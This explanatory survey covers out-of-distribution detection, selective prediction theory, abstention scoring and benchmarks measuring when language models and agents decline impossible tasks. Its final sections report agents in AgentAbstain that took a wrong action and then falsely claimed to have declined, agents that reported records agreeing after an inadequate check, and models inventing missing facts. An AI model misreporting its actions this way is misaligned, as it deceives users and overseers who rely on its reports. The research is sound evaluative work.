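Developers can try to improve a detector by training the network on outliers, images that belong to none of its classes. A common method rewards the network for giving all classes equal probability on these images. Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue in *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) that this training damages generalization, because the network learns to be unsure when an image lacks some of the usual features, as a noisy photograph of a cat does.

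They state the conflict as a lower limit on G, the network's average loss on altered images of known classes:

G ≥ C − √2 · (L − log K)^½ − 2d

K is the number of classes, C is a constant, and L is the loss that outlier training minimizes, measured on the new kinds of object the network encounters in use. L reaches its minimum, log K, when the network gives every class equal probability on those objects. The middle term is then zero, which raises the lower limit on G. d measures how differently networks of a given type can treat altered familiar images and new kinds of object. If d is large, the limit is too low to be useful. Zhang, Feng and colleagues expect d to be small in practice, because some new kinds closely resemble known ones.

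G is a cross-entropy loss, which rises when a network becomes less confident even if its top answer stays correct. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the network gives more wrong answers, and the case for real harm depends on experiments. In the main experiment, the researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10, then tested them on clean photographs, photographs with added noise, and images of unfamiliar kinds. The last column below gives the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepted when it was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

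| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with softmax confidence | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| Equal probabilities on outliers | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| High energy on outliers | 96.1% | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| POEM, a more elaborate energy method | 94.3% | 78.9% | 3.3% |
| DUL, their own method | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |

Outlier training greatly improved detection but lowered accuracy on noisy images by 8 to 15 percentage points. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, except with POEM, so a developer who tested only on clean images could easily miss the drop. In a separate experiment, Li, Lu and colleagues also found that outlier training lowered accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images by more than 10%.

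How much outlier training increases errors on noisy images depends on the strength of the training. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues gave the energy method a very small weight, the share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 20.6% to 14.7%, with no increase in errors on noisy images. At a thousand times that weight, the share fell to 6.1%, but errors on noisy images rose from 9.6% to 24.4%. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, outlier training lowered accuracy on noisy images by at most about 1.5 points, but it barely improved detection and sometimes made it worse.

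### Methods that improve both

Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL) avoids most of the conflict by separating the strength of the network's evidence from its class probabilities. The network produces a positive number for each class, and each class's probability is its share of the total. The numbers 90, 5 and 5 give probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, and so do 18, 1 and 1, but the smaller total represents weaker evidence. DUL trains the network to produce a smaller total on outliers while keeping the probabilities unchanged. A detector can then use the total to identify outliers, and the classifier can still give its best answer on a noisy image of a cat.

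DUL needs outlier images for training. ImageNet also remains difficult for it. In the 200-class test, DUL still accepted 49% of unfamiliar images, compared with 58% for ordinary softmax confidence.

A less demanding option is data augmentation, in which developers train on altered copies of familiar images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each photograph. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-1K from 76.2% to 77.6% and, combined with ASH, raised near-OOD AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2%. It also improved both measures when the familiar set included altered images. They suggest that varied training images make a network rely less on accidental cues, such as fine textures, that unfamiliar objects may share. Because AugMix doesn't train the network to be unsure about anything, it avoids the conflict that outlier training creates.

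However, unfamiliar inputs are not always easier to detect with a more accurate network. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on each of 56 versions of one network design, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. Up to the standard version's accuracy of 76.2%, detection tended to improve with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, there was almost no relationship (−0.08). The newer training methods often compress a network's features, so the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

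This study is the best support from image recognition for the third premise, because the design and the training images stayed the same while performance improved. It supports the claim that detection stops improving, but not that it collapses. It is also limited because it measured accuracy on familiar kinds of photograph, which is only a rough guide to how well a network generalizes to altered ones.

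### Broad pretraining

However, networks that gain breadth from more varied training data can also be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with two models of similar size that had first trained on much larger collections of images. DINOv2, a Meta model that learns from unlabelled images, beat the ordinary classifier on both accuracy and detection in every test. CLIP was much better on far-OOD images but had mixed results on near-OOD ones.

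Training on more varied data tends to make a network learn more features, including some that its eventual task doesn't require. A network trained only to separate cats from trucks may have no feature for dogs, but one trained on a wider range of images probably does. The third premise is therefore too strong, since at least one common way of broadening a model also improves detection.

The improvement is slow for near-OOD images. Li, Lu and colleagues estimated the best possible result for a model's features by training a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, this classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard near-OOD set. Real detectors did worse because they have to be built without knowing which features will matter. Features that worked well for one unfamiliar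 dataset often worked poorly for another.

Adding a "none of these" class has the same limitation. In another of their experiments, a network learned to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as training examples for the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans into that class but often failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

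### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web

The benefit of pretraining is hard to measure because a model trained on much of the web may already have seen what it is tested on, a problem that *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) calls information leakage. A photograph can be outside ImageNet's classes and still show something that appeared thousands of times in CLIP's training data. High scores on such images show that the model can recognize things outside a given list, but they are weak evidence that it would detect something it had never encountered. The survey recommends testing on specialized material such as pathology slides and satellite images.

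The same problem affects tests of generalization. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that blur and compression artefacts, once standard examples of unfamiliar distortion, are common in web images. They designed six distortions that should be new even to web-trained models. Systems such as Gemini and GPT-4o had considerable trouble with these, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers. Performance on unfamiliar images has therefore improved, and not only because models had already seen the kinds of distortion used in older tests. However, *OODBench* (2026) found that every vision-language model it tested did significantly worse on its hard unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

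For a company with a web-trained invoice reader, much of the detection problem becomes one of checking whether an invoice is within scope. The model's training data probably included many yen invoices, so a new one need not register as unfamiliar. As long as the model reads the currency correctly, the old list of currency codes can stop the payment. Broad knowledge might even help with the Canadian invoice, if the model takes the supplier's Toronto address into account.

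## The theory of declining to answer

Confidence scores and detectors produce a number for each input, but a designer still has to choose the threshold at which the system should stop. Selective prediction is the theory of that choice. A selective predictor combines a predictor f, which answers every input, with a selection rule g, which either releases that answer or declines. The network f remains a total function, so the ability to stop comes from g.

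### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow, who studied machines that recognize printed characters, published the best such rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). A wrong answer costs 1, a rejection costs d and a right answer costs nothing. Suppose the most probable answer to an input is right with probability p:

- Answering costs 1 with probability 1 − p, so its average cost is 1 − p.
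- Rejecting always costs d.

Answering is therefore at least as good as rejecting when 1 − p ≤ d, which means p ≥ 1 − d.

If a wrong payment costs the invoice company €50 on average and a clerk's check costs €1, then d is 1/50, or 0.02. The company should pay without a check only when the reader is at least 98% likely to be right. If a check costs €10, the threshold falls to 80%.

Chow also worked out how errors and rejections trade off. When d falls slightly, the system starts to reject inputs whose chance of error is almost exactly d. Rejecting another 1% of inputs therefore prevents one error in every 200 inputs at d = 0.5, but only one in every 5,000 at d = 0.02.

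The derivation makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, so the rule also holds for unfamiliar inputs, as long as p is the true probability of being right. In practice the reader has only its own estimate of p. If it is 95% confident that a yen invoice is in yuan, a company with a threshold of 80% will pay the invoice, even though the true probability that the reader is right is zero.

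### Risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

coverage = P(g(x) = 1)

selective risk = P(f(x) is wrong | g(x) = 1)

The table below lists ten invented invoices in order of the reader's confidence. The last two columns show the results if the company sets its threshold at each row's confidence.

| Confidence | Right? | Coverage | Selective risk |
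|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Yes | 10% | 0% |
| 98% | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| 96% | Yes | 30% | 0% |
| 95% | No (yen read as yuan) | 40% | 25.0% |
| 91% | Yes | 50% | 20.0% |
| 88% | Yes | 60% | 16.7% |
| 80% | Yes | 70% | 14.3% |
| 72% | No | 80% | 25.0% |
| 61% | Yes | 90% | 22.2% |
| 55% | No | 100% | 30.0% |

With d = 0.2, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 80%. The company pays seven invoices and sends three to a clerk, at a total cost of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. Paying all ten would cost 3, and sending all ten to the clerk would cost 2. In hindsight, a threshold of 96% would have cost only 1.4, because it would have stopped the yen invoice. It would also have sent the clerk four invoices that the reader had read correctly.

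### Guarantees for familiar inputs

Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener, in *On the Foundations of Noise-Free Selective Classification* (2010), asked when a system can answer without being wrong. Their method keeps every rule that fits all the training examples and answers only when they all give the same answer. Suppose documents wider than some unknown boundary are invoices and narrower ones are receipts. The widest receipt in training measures 9 cm and the narrowest invoice 18 cm, so any boundary between the two fits. The system labels everything up to 9 cm a receipt and everything from 18 cm an invoice, and it declines to answer in between. The true boundary is one of those that fit, so the system makes no errors.

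The assumption about distributions is needed to estimate how often the system declines. With 999 training documents and one new one, the new document can fall in the gap only if it is the widest receipt or the narrowest invoice of the thousand. If all the documents come from the same distribution, they are equally likely to hold each position, so the chance is at most 2 in 1,000. If the company starts to receive documents 14.8 cm wide, this calculation no longer applies, and the system declines all of them. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that with richer classes of rules, coverage can be zero even on data from the training distribution.

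A change in the inputs therefore reduces this method's coverage, but its answers stay correct as long as the true rule is still in the class. New kinds of input can also break that condition. Every boundary between 9 and 18 cm classifies the 84 cm poster as an invoice, so the system answers "invoice", which is wrong because the poster is neither an invoice nor a receipt.

Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), presented a method that allows some errors but works with any trained network. The user chooses a tolerable error rate, and the method uses labelled examples the network has not seen to look for a confidence threshold that meets it. Suppose the invoice reader answers 300 such examples above a certain threshold and gets them all right. If its true error rate there were 1%, the chance of 300 right answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰,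 or about 5%. The company can therefore be 95% sure that the rate is no more than 1%. Trying several thresholds requires a somewhat stricter test, because each one is another chance to pass by luck. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed with 99.9% confidence that the right class would be among the network's top five guesses for 98% of the images it answered, while answering almost 60% of them all.

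The guarantee based on 0.99³⁰⁰ holds only if the 300 test invoices and all future ones are independent draws from one distribution. If a tenth of next month's invoices are in yen, the company has no guarantee about its error rate.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a list of possible answers instead of one. For the invoice reader, it could work like this:

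1. Take 99 labelled invoices that the reader did not train on. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the reader gave to the correct currency.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, which might be 0.7.
3. For a new invoice, list every currency with a score of at most 0.7, meaning a probability of at least 30%.

If the new invoice comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, so the list contains the right currency at least 90% of the time, however badly calibrated the reader is. The company can pay when the list has exactly one currency and call the clerk otherwise.

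The 90% is an average over all invoices, including those that go to the clerk. If 500 of 1,000 invoices get a list with only one currency, and all 100 misses are among them, the selective risk is 20%. The ranking argument also fails when the new invoice comes from a different source. For a yen invoice, none of the four currencies is correct, so the list is always wrong.

Statisticians have extended conformal prediction to handle some changes in the data. One extension gives more weight to calibration examples of a kind that has become more common, but it can't do this for a kind that is missing from the calibration set. Another moves the threshold after each outcome. This keeps the long-run share of misses near its target for any sequence of inputs, but the system must be given the right answer after each prediction, and it adjusts only after mistakes have happened.

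### Learning to say "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (2008), by Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh, drops the assumption of a shared distribution and lets an adversary choose the inputs in any order. The learner must either predict accurately or output "I don't know", and it sees the correct answer only in the second case. The theory limits how many times the learner can output "I don't know".

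One of their examples is a bar with a troublemaker and a peacemaker among its regulars. A fight breaks out whenever the troublemaker is there without the peacemaker. The owner knows this but not who the two people are, and wants to predict each evening whether there will be a fight. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs. The owner predicts only when all the pairs not yet ruled out give the same answer. Otherwise the owner says "I don't know" and sees what happens, which rules out at least one pair. The owner therefore says "I don't know" at most 89 times, whichever regulars turn up each evening.

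A learner that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" far more often than an ordinary learner would make mistakes. If a lock opens for one of 1,000 combinations, a learner that predicts "closed" until it sees the lock open makes one mistake, while a learner that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" 999 times. In the paper-width example, an adversary could choose a width inside the remaining gap every time, so the learner would never stop having to say it.

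This framework requires someone to answer the learner's questions. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee that needs no such help and holds for arbitrary test inputs, even ones an adversary has chosen. The learner receives labelled training examples from a distribution P and the unlabelled test inputs. For any class of rules with a finite VC dimension, it achieves a low error rate on the test inputs and rarely rejects inputs from P.

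The learner can use the unlabelled test inputs to search for rules that fit the training labels but contradict its own answers on those inputs. Where it finds such a rule, the training data do not determine the answer, and it should decline. However, the limit on rejections covers only P, so the system may decline every input from outside P. The method also assumes that one fixed function gives the correct answers in training and in use. The Canadian invoice breaks that assumption, because the same "$" now has a different correct answer.

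### Asking for help before irreversible mistakes

Learning theory usually allows a learner to make mistakes as long as its average performance improves. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied agents for which some mistakes are irreparable. In each round, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is the product of its chances in each one. An agent with a 99.9% chance of staying safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of getting through them all. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. They also require the share of rounds in which the agent needs the mentor to shrink.

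They prove that in general no agent can do both, even if the inputs all come from one distribution. Their proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. A wrong action adds little risk in any one round, but the risk accumulates. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. If wrong actions carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, as the construction allows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, compared with 100% for the mentor.

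The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an ordinary learner could learn. The agent in the 2024 paper then works as follows:

1. It keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have matched the mentor's past answers.
2. It asks the mentor in a small random share of rounds to keep these weights up to date.
3. In other rounds, it picks a policy and looks up the action that policy proposes. It then finds the most similar earlier input for which the mentor chose the same action.
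4. If that input is close enough, the agent acts. Otherwise it asks.

Ordinary learning keeps wrong actions rare, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the harm from each one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lowers the bound on the number of questions and extends the result to environments where actions affect what happens next and some states are impossible to leave. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while the share of rounds in which it asks approaches zero.

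Both bounds depend on n, the number of features that describe an input. The number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in the 2024 paper and T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in the 2025 one, where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Features (n) | Questions, 2024 bound | Questions, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 100,000 |
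| 5 | 534,000 | 316,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |

These are upper limits for particular algorithms, and better ones might need less help. But the growth with n somewhat supports the premise that broader generalization doesn't extend the ability to stop. A system that handles more varied situations usually needs more features to tell them apart, and under these bounds it would need help much more often.

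Both results also assume what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, meaning that an action the mentor approved for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one. The agent needs a way to measure how far a new input is from those it has asked about, though it doesn't need to know how to describe its inputs. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs are meant to measure this distance, but current ones do it poorly when an unfamiliar input resembles a familiar one. If the detector places a yen invoice close to a yuan invoice, the agent will pay without asking.

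*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies the problem without a mentor. The agent has an existing policy that works well on familiar inputs, and in each round it either follows that policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the possible loss grows as inputs get further from the familiar ones. An agent that acts in the first round whatever the input can have an infinite expected loss. If every input is far from the familiar ones, no agent can safely find out whether acting would be better than abstaining.

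Their algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar inputs at a distance of ln T, where T is the number of rounds, and always abstains beyond it. Inside, it divides the inputs into small regions and acts in each until the results show that acting there does harm. It still makes mistakes, but only ones of limited size. Over a million rounds, the boundary is at a distance of 13.8, and if the chance of an input lying beyond distance r is 1/r, the agent declines about 72,000 inputs without ever learning whether it could have handled them. The proof assumes that all inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so it covers rare, extreme inputs but not a world that changes over time.

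### Scoring "I don't know"

Language models can decline to answer by saying so, and whether they do depends partly on how developers score their answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then scores p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

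Their remedy is to choose a confidence level t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess then beats "I don't know", which scores 0, when

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. For t = 0.8 the penalty is 0.8/0.2 = 4 points:

| Chance of being right | Guess, no penalty | Guess, penalty of 4 | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
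| 50% | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

This is Chow's rule in another form. Compared with a right answer, "I don't know" loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 5, so d is 1/5 and the threshold is 80%. Kang and colleagues used the same scores to train their image system to abstain.

Kalai and colleagues add two proposals to this old idea. Test instructions should state the penalty, so that a model can adjust its caution accordingly, and the change should apply to the main benchmarks that developers compete on. They argue that a separate test for made-up answers does little good if all the prominent tests reward guessing.

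In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, and Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%. When the instructions stated a penalty of 1 point for wrong answers, the safeguard raised all four scores, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who wanted a high score would therefore adopt the safeguard only under the second scoring system.

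### Training with a reward for abstaining

Developers can also build such scores into training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen-3-4B and Granite-3.3-2B, on four-choice medical exam questions with an added "I don't know" option. A right answer earned +1, a wrong answer earned −1, and "I don't know" earned a reward r that they varied. A guess with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so it beats abstaining when p is above (1 + r)/2.

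| Reward for "I don't know" | Guessing pays above | Qwen: right / wrong / "I don't know" | Granite: right / wrong / "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16% | 15 / 6 / 78% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41% | 0 / 0 / 100% |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, even a blind guess among four choices did as well as abstaining, and neither model abstained. Both abstained more as the reward rose, but Granite went from abstaining on 7% of questions to 100% over a fairly small range of rewards, so it stopped answering even the questions it would have got right.

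Before this training, Qwen with the extra option gave 65.4% right answers and 27.3% wrong ones. After training with a reward of 0.3, it lost about one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful errors are. With no penalty for wrong answers, its score on 100 questions falls from 65.4 to 48, but with a penalty of 4 points per wrong answer, it rises from −43.8 to 6.8.

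Granite almost never said "I don't know" to open-ended mathematics problems, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. The trained model answered every problem, getting 66% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues then tried first training the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were replaced with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, that version got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Compared with the version that always answered, its wrong answers fell by 8 percentage points and its right answers by 31. The test sets contained only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but the drop in right answers is large. These experiments show that rewards can change how often a small model abstains, but they are much weaker evidence that the model learns which questions to decline.

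### Objections to the scoring account

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) argues that no change of incentives can eliminate made-up answers. One proof lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, and so on down the list, so that every model is wrong at least once. Another uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish, which no algorithm can solve in every case.

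Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer from a fixed database of facts, use a calculator for sums and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would answer few questions but make nothing up. The proofs by Mohsin and colleagues don't rule this out, because they either count an abstention as a wrong answer or don't allow one. They show that no model can answer every question correctly, which limits coverage at zero risk. Kalai and colleagues do expect errors after a model's initial training on text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they predict that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage.

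It is also unclear how much of today's models' guessing is due to benchmarks. The scoring argument proves that a model built to maximize accuracy should guess, but it doesn't show how closely developers follow these scores, or how much less their models would guess under different ones. Outside tests, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state how confident they want a model to be, and the harm from a wrong answer varies with the question. A model that abstains well under a stated penalty may still have to estimate the harm of a wrong answer when someone asks about the load limit of a lift.

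The most serious difficulty with the rule p > t is that it requires a good estimate of p. When Kalai and colleagues raised the stated penalty to 3 and then 9 points, all four models abstained more, but without the safeguard each scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. A model as overconfident as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right about 82% of the time in the *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* audit, would clear a 90% threshold on nearly every question. With a penalty of 9, it would score 0.82 − 0.18 × 9, or −0.8 points per question.

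## How often language models and agents decline when they should

A language model that overestimates its chance of being right will answer too often, even under a good scoring rule. Researchers can measure this by giving models questions nobody could answer and tasks nobody could complete, then counting how many they decline. These counts test the argument's third premise, that broader generalization doesn't extend the ability to stop. Language models and the agents built on them are the most general learned systems in wide use, so the premise ought to hold for them if it holds anywhere.

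Most of the test items are impossible rather than unfamiliar. A question may leave out a fact needed to answer it, or a task may require a tool the agent doesn't have. A system that declines such items is fail-stop in the looser sense.

### Questions with no answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, brought together 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds:

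- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer has changed since the model's training data ended.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a necessary fact, as when a vet prescribes a drug by body weight and the owner asks for the dose without giving the dog's weight.
- The user's intention is unclear.

The unanswerable mathematics and science questions were ordinary problems with everything before the final sentence deleted. For example, "A supplier sends 12 invoices for €40 each. How much does the company owe?" would become "How much does the company owe?"

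A model could abstain by saying it didn't know, asking for a missing fact or pointing out a flaw in the question. A small language model classified each response as abstaining or not, and matched human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. The datasets also contain answerable questions, but when models abstained, the question was usually unanswerable.

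Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Model size made almost no difference. The largest Llama 3.1 model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest but had about the same average recall. More accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining either. Models that answered more mathematics problems correctly also abstained more on the incomplete ones, but on questions about recent events the more accurate models abstained less.

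### The effect of reasoning training

Reasoning models have had extra training to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on, and the models often made up facts missing from the questions.

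The researchers cut off each model's reasoning after 4,096 tokens and made it answer, which might have caused some of the failures. If so, a higher limit should improve abstention. When they raised the limit for s1.1 from 512 tokens to 4,096, its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but its abstention stayed level on one dataset and got worse on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in a similar test.

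In Tülu 3, the loss may arise in the last stage of training. Its developers published a copy of the model from each stage. Training on example answers and then on human preferences made the model decline more often when it should, for most kinds of question but not for those with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning with a reward for verifiably correct answers, made it decline less often when it should. Such a reward favours guessing, as most benchmarks do.

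All these models date from early 2025 or before. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models from six families, and told the models that information might be missing. The gap between accuracy on answerable questions and accuracy on unanswerable ones was larger in the reasoning versions than in the ordinary ones. They conclude that reasoning training makes models worse at abstaining. However, the gap would also grow if reasoning training improved accuracy on answerable questions and left abstention unchanged, so it is weaker evidence of a decline than a fall in recall would be.

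They also gave 24 of the questions to people and analysed 83 participants' responses. People recognized unanswerable questions well above chance and better than every reasoning model. They had some of the same bias, though, as they too recognized answerable mathematics problems better than unanswerable ones. Their task was also easier, because they chose between two buttons after seeing examples of both kinds of question.

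The drop in abstention seems reversible. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained several small reasoning models with a reward that penalized any reasoning after the model had worked out whether information was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, the models answered ordinary questions about as well as before, and their reasoning became 44% shorter. The training questions came from the same collections as the test questions, so the gain may be smaller on other material.

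### Detecting the flaw and answering anyway

A model may answer an impossible question because it does not detect the flaw, or because it detects the flaw but this has too little effect on its answer. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of the second cause in five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models mathematics problems that had been made unsolvable, such as finding the value of [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] without a definition of ⊗, and instructed them to reply "I don't know" if information was missing.

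The models abstained on 17% to 54% of the problems that called for it. In the two families that included two sizes, the larger model abstained more often. Some of the failures were confident answers based on invented details. In others, the model repeated itself until it reached the 10,000-token limit, which acted like a watchdog timer on a frozen program.

Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the repetitive attempts, the model answered "I don't know" at least once. Because such a short reply could be luck, the researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem had no answer, and many explanations were correct. However, this request tells the model that the problem is unanswerable, so a correct explanation doesn't prove that the model had already found the flaw.

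Their measurements inside the models avoid this difficulty. They trained a simple classifier to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones using only the model's internal activations. By the end of the reasoning, it was right more than 80% of the time for most of the models. The activations therefore contained the information, though a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses.

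Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters at the moment before the first word of a reply. For each question they calculated a margin by taking the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracting the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Don't know". A positive margin means that the top answer token is more probable than the top abstention token. On one unanswerable question the margin was 3.25, which made the answer token e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

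The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did react to the flaw. But it was still positive for an average of 27% of these questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

A language model processes its input in layers, each of which adds to a running total that determines the scores. Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components that favour answering are more common in the earlier layers. Even when a model abstained, its total moved towards answering through the first 80% of the layers and only then turned back. On many unanswerable questions, this correction was too late and too weak to make the model abstain.

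The researchers checked this by changing the strength of the components. Moderately strengthening those that favour abstention cut wrongful answers from 30% to 20%. Even a thousandfold increase didn't eliminate wrongful answers, whereas strengthening the components that favour answering almost eliminated wrongful abstentions. But removing these components made the models answer more often, which doesn't fit a simple contest between the two sets. The components that favour answering apparently also help to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

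### Agents and matched pairs of tasks

An agent can do harm before it reports a problem, so its words alone don't show whether it stopped. *AgentAbstain* evaluates both the words and the actions of 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in each pair differ by a single change that makes one wrong to carry out. In one pair, the agent must check that relief supplies are available before it requests them, but in the second version it has no tool for checking.

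The agent passes the feasible version of a task if it does the work. It passes the infeasible version if it refuses or asks for clarification without first making any change the task called for. A program checks the log of actions, and another language model judges the final message. The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent passes both versions.

Paired accuracy is the share of tasks for which an agent passes both the feasible and the infeasible version. An agent that always acts passes every feasible version but fails every infeasible one, so it scores zero, as does an agent that always refuses. An agent that ignores the task and refuses at random with probability q passes both versions with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

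The best agent, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. Agents acted correctly on 80.6% of the feasible tasks and abstained correctly on 59.1% of the others. Results varied widely with the reason for stopping, as the averages over the 17 models show:

| Reason to stop | Example | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A tool is missing | No tool for checking relief supplies | 67% |
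| A tool keeps failing | Traveller verification returns only errors | 56% |
| A danger emerges during the task | A file turns out to be under a legal hold | 55% |
| A detail is missing | The user doesn't say which patient | 51% |
| The request is ambiguous | "Clean up my Gmail" | 39% |
| The stakes are too high | A $5 million transfer from a personal account | 36% |
| The instructions conflict | Book the same cabin class and a different one | 33% |
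| The evidence conflicts | Locations 7 km apart within ten minutes, on foot | 28% |

As with conventional programs, errors of form are easier to catch than errors of meaning. An agent can notice that a tool is missing by reading the list of available tools, but it has to work out that nobody walks 7 km in ten minutes. None of the models tested on that case worked this out. Some called a tool that checked only whether the times matched, then reported that the records agreed.

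Agents were no more likely to abstain correctly when a mistake would do more than give the user wrong information. They did so on 58.5% of tasks that involved an action, such as sending an email, and on 61.8% of tasks that asked only for information.

In 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent avoided the wrong action but didn't tell the user. *AgentAbstain* scores them as failures because the user doesn't learn that anything is wrong, although withholding the action is the safe part of a fail-silent response. If these runs counted as passes, the best paired accuracy would rise to 74.7%. In another 2.6% of runs, the agent took the wrong action and then falsely claimed to have declined.

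### Agents that had seen the reason to stop

In three of the eight groups, the agent can learn of the problem only from a tool's output during the task. In 74% of the failures in these groups, the agent had already received the relevant output. In 23% it never called the tool that would have revealed the problem, and in 3% it acted before the problem was visible. *AgentAbstain* concludes that most of these are failures of compliance rather than awareness.

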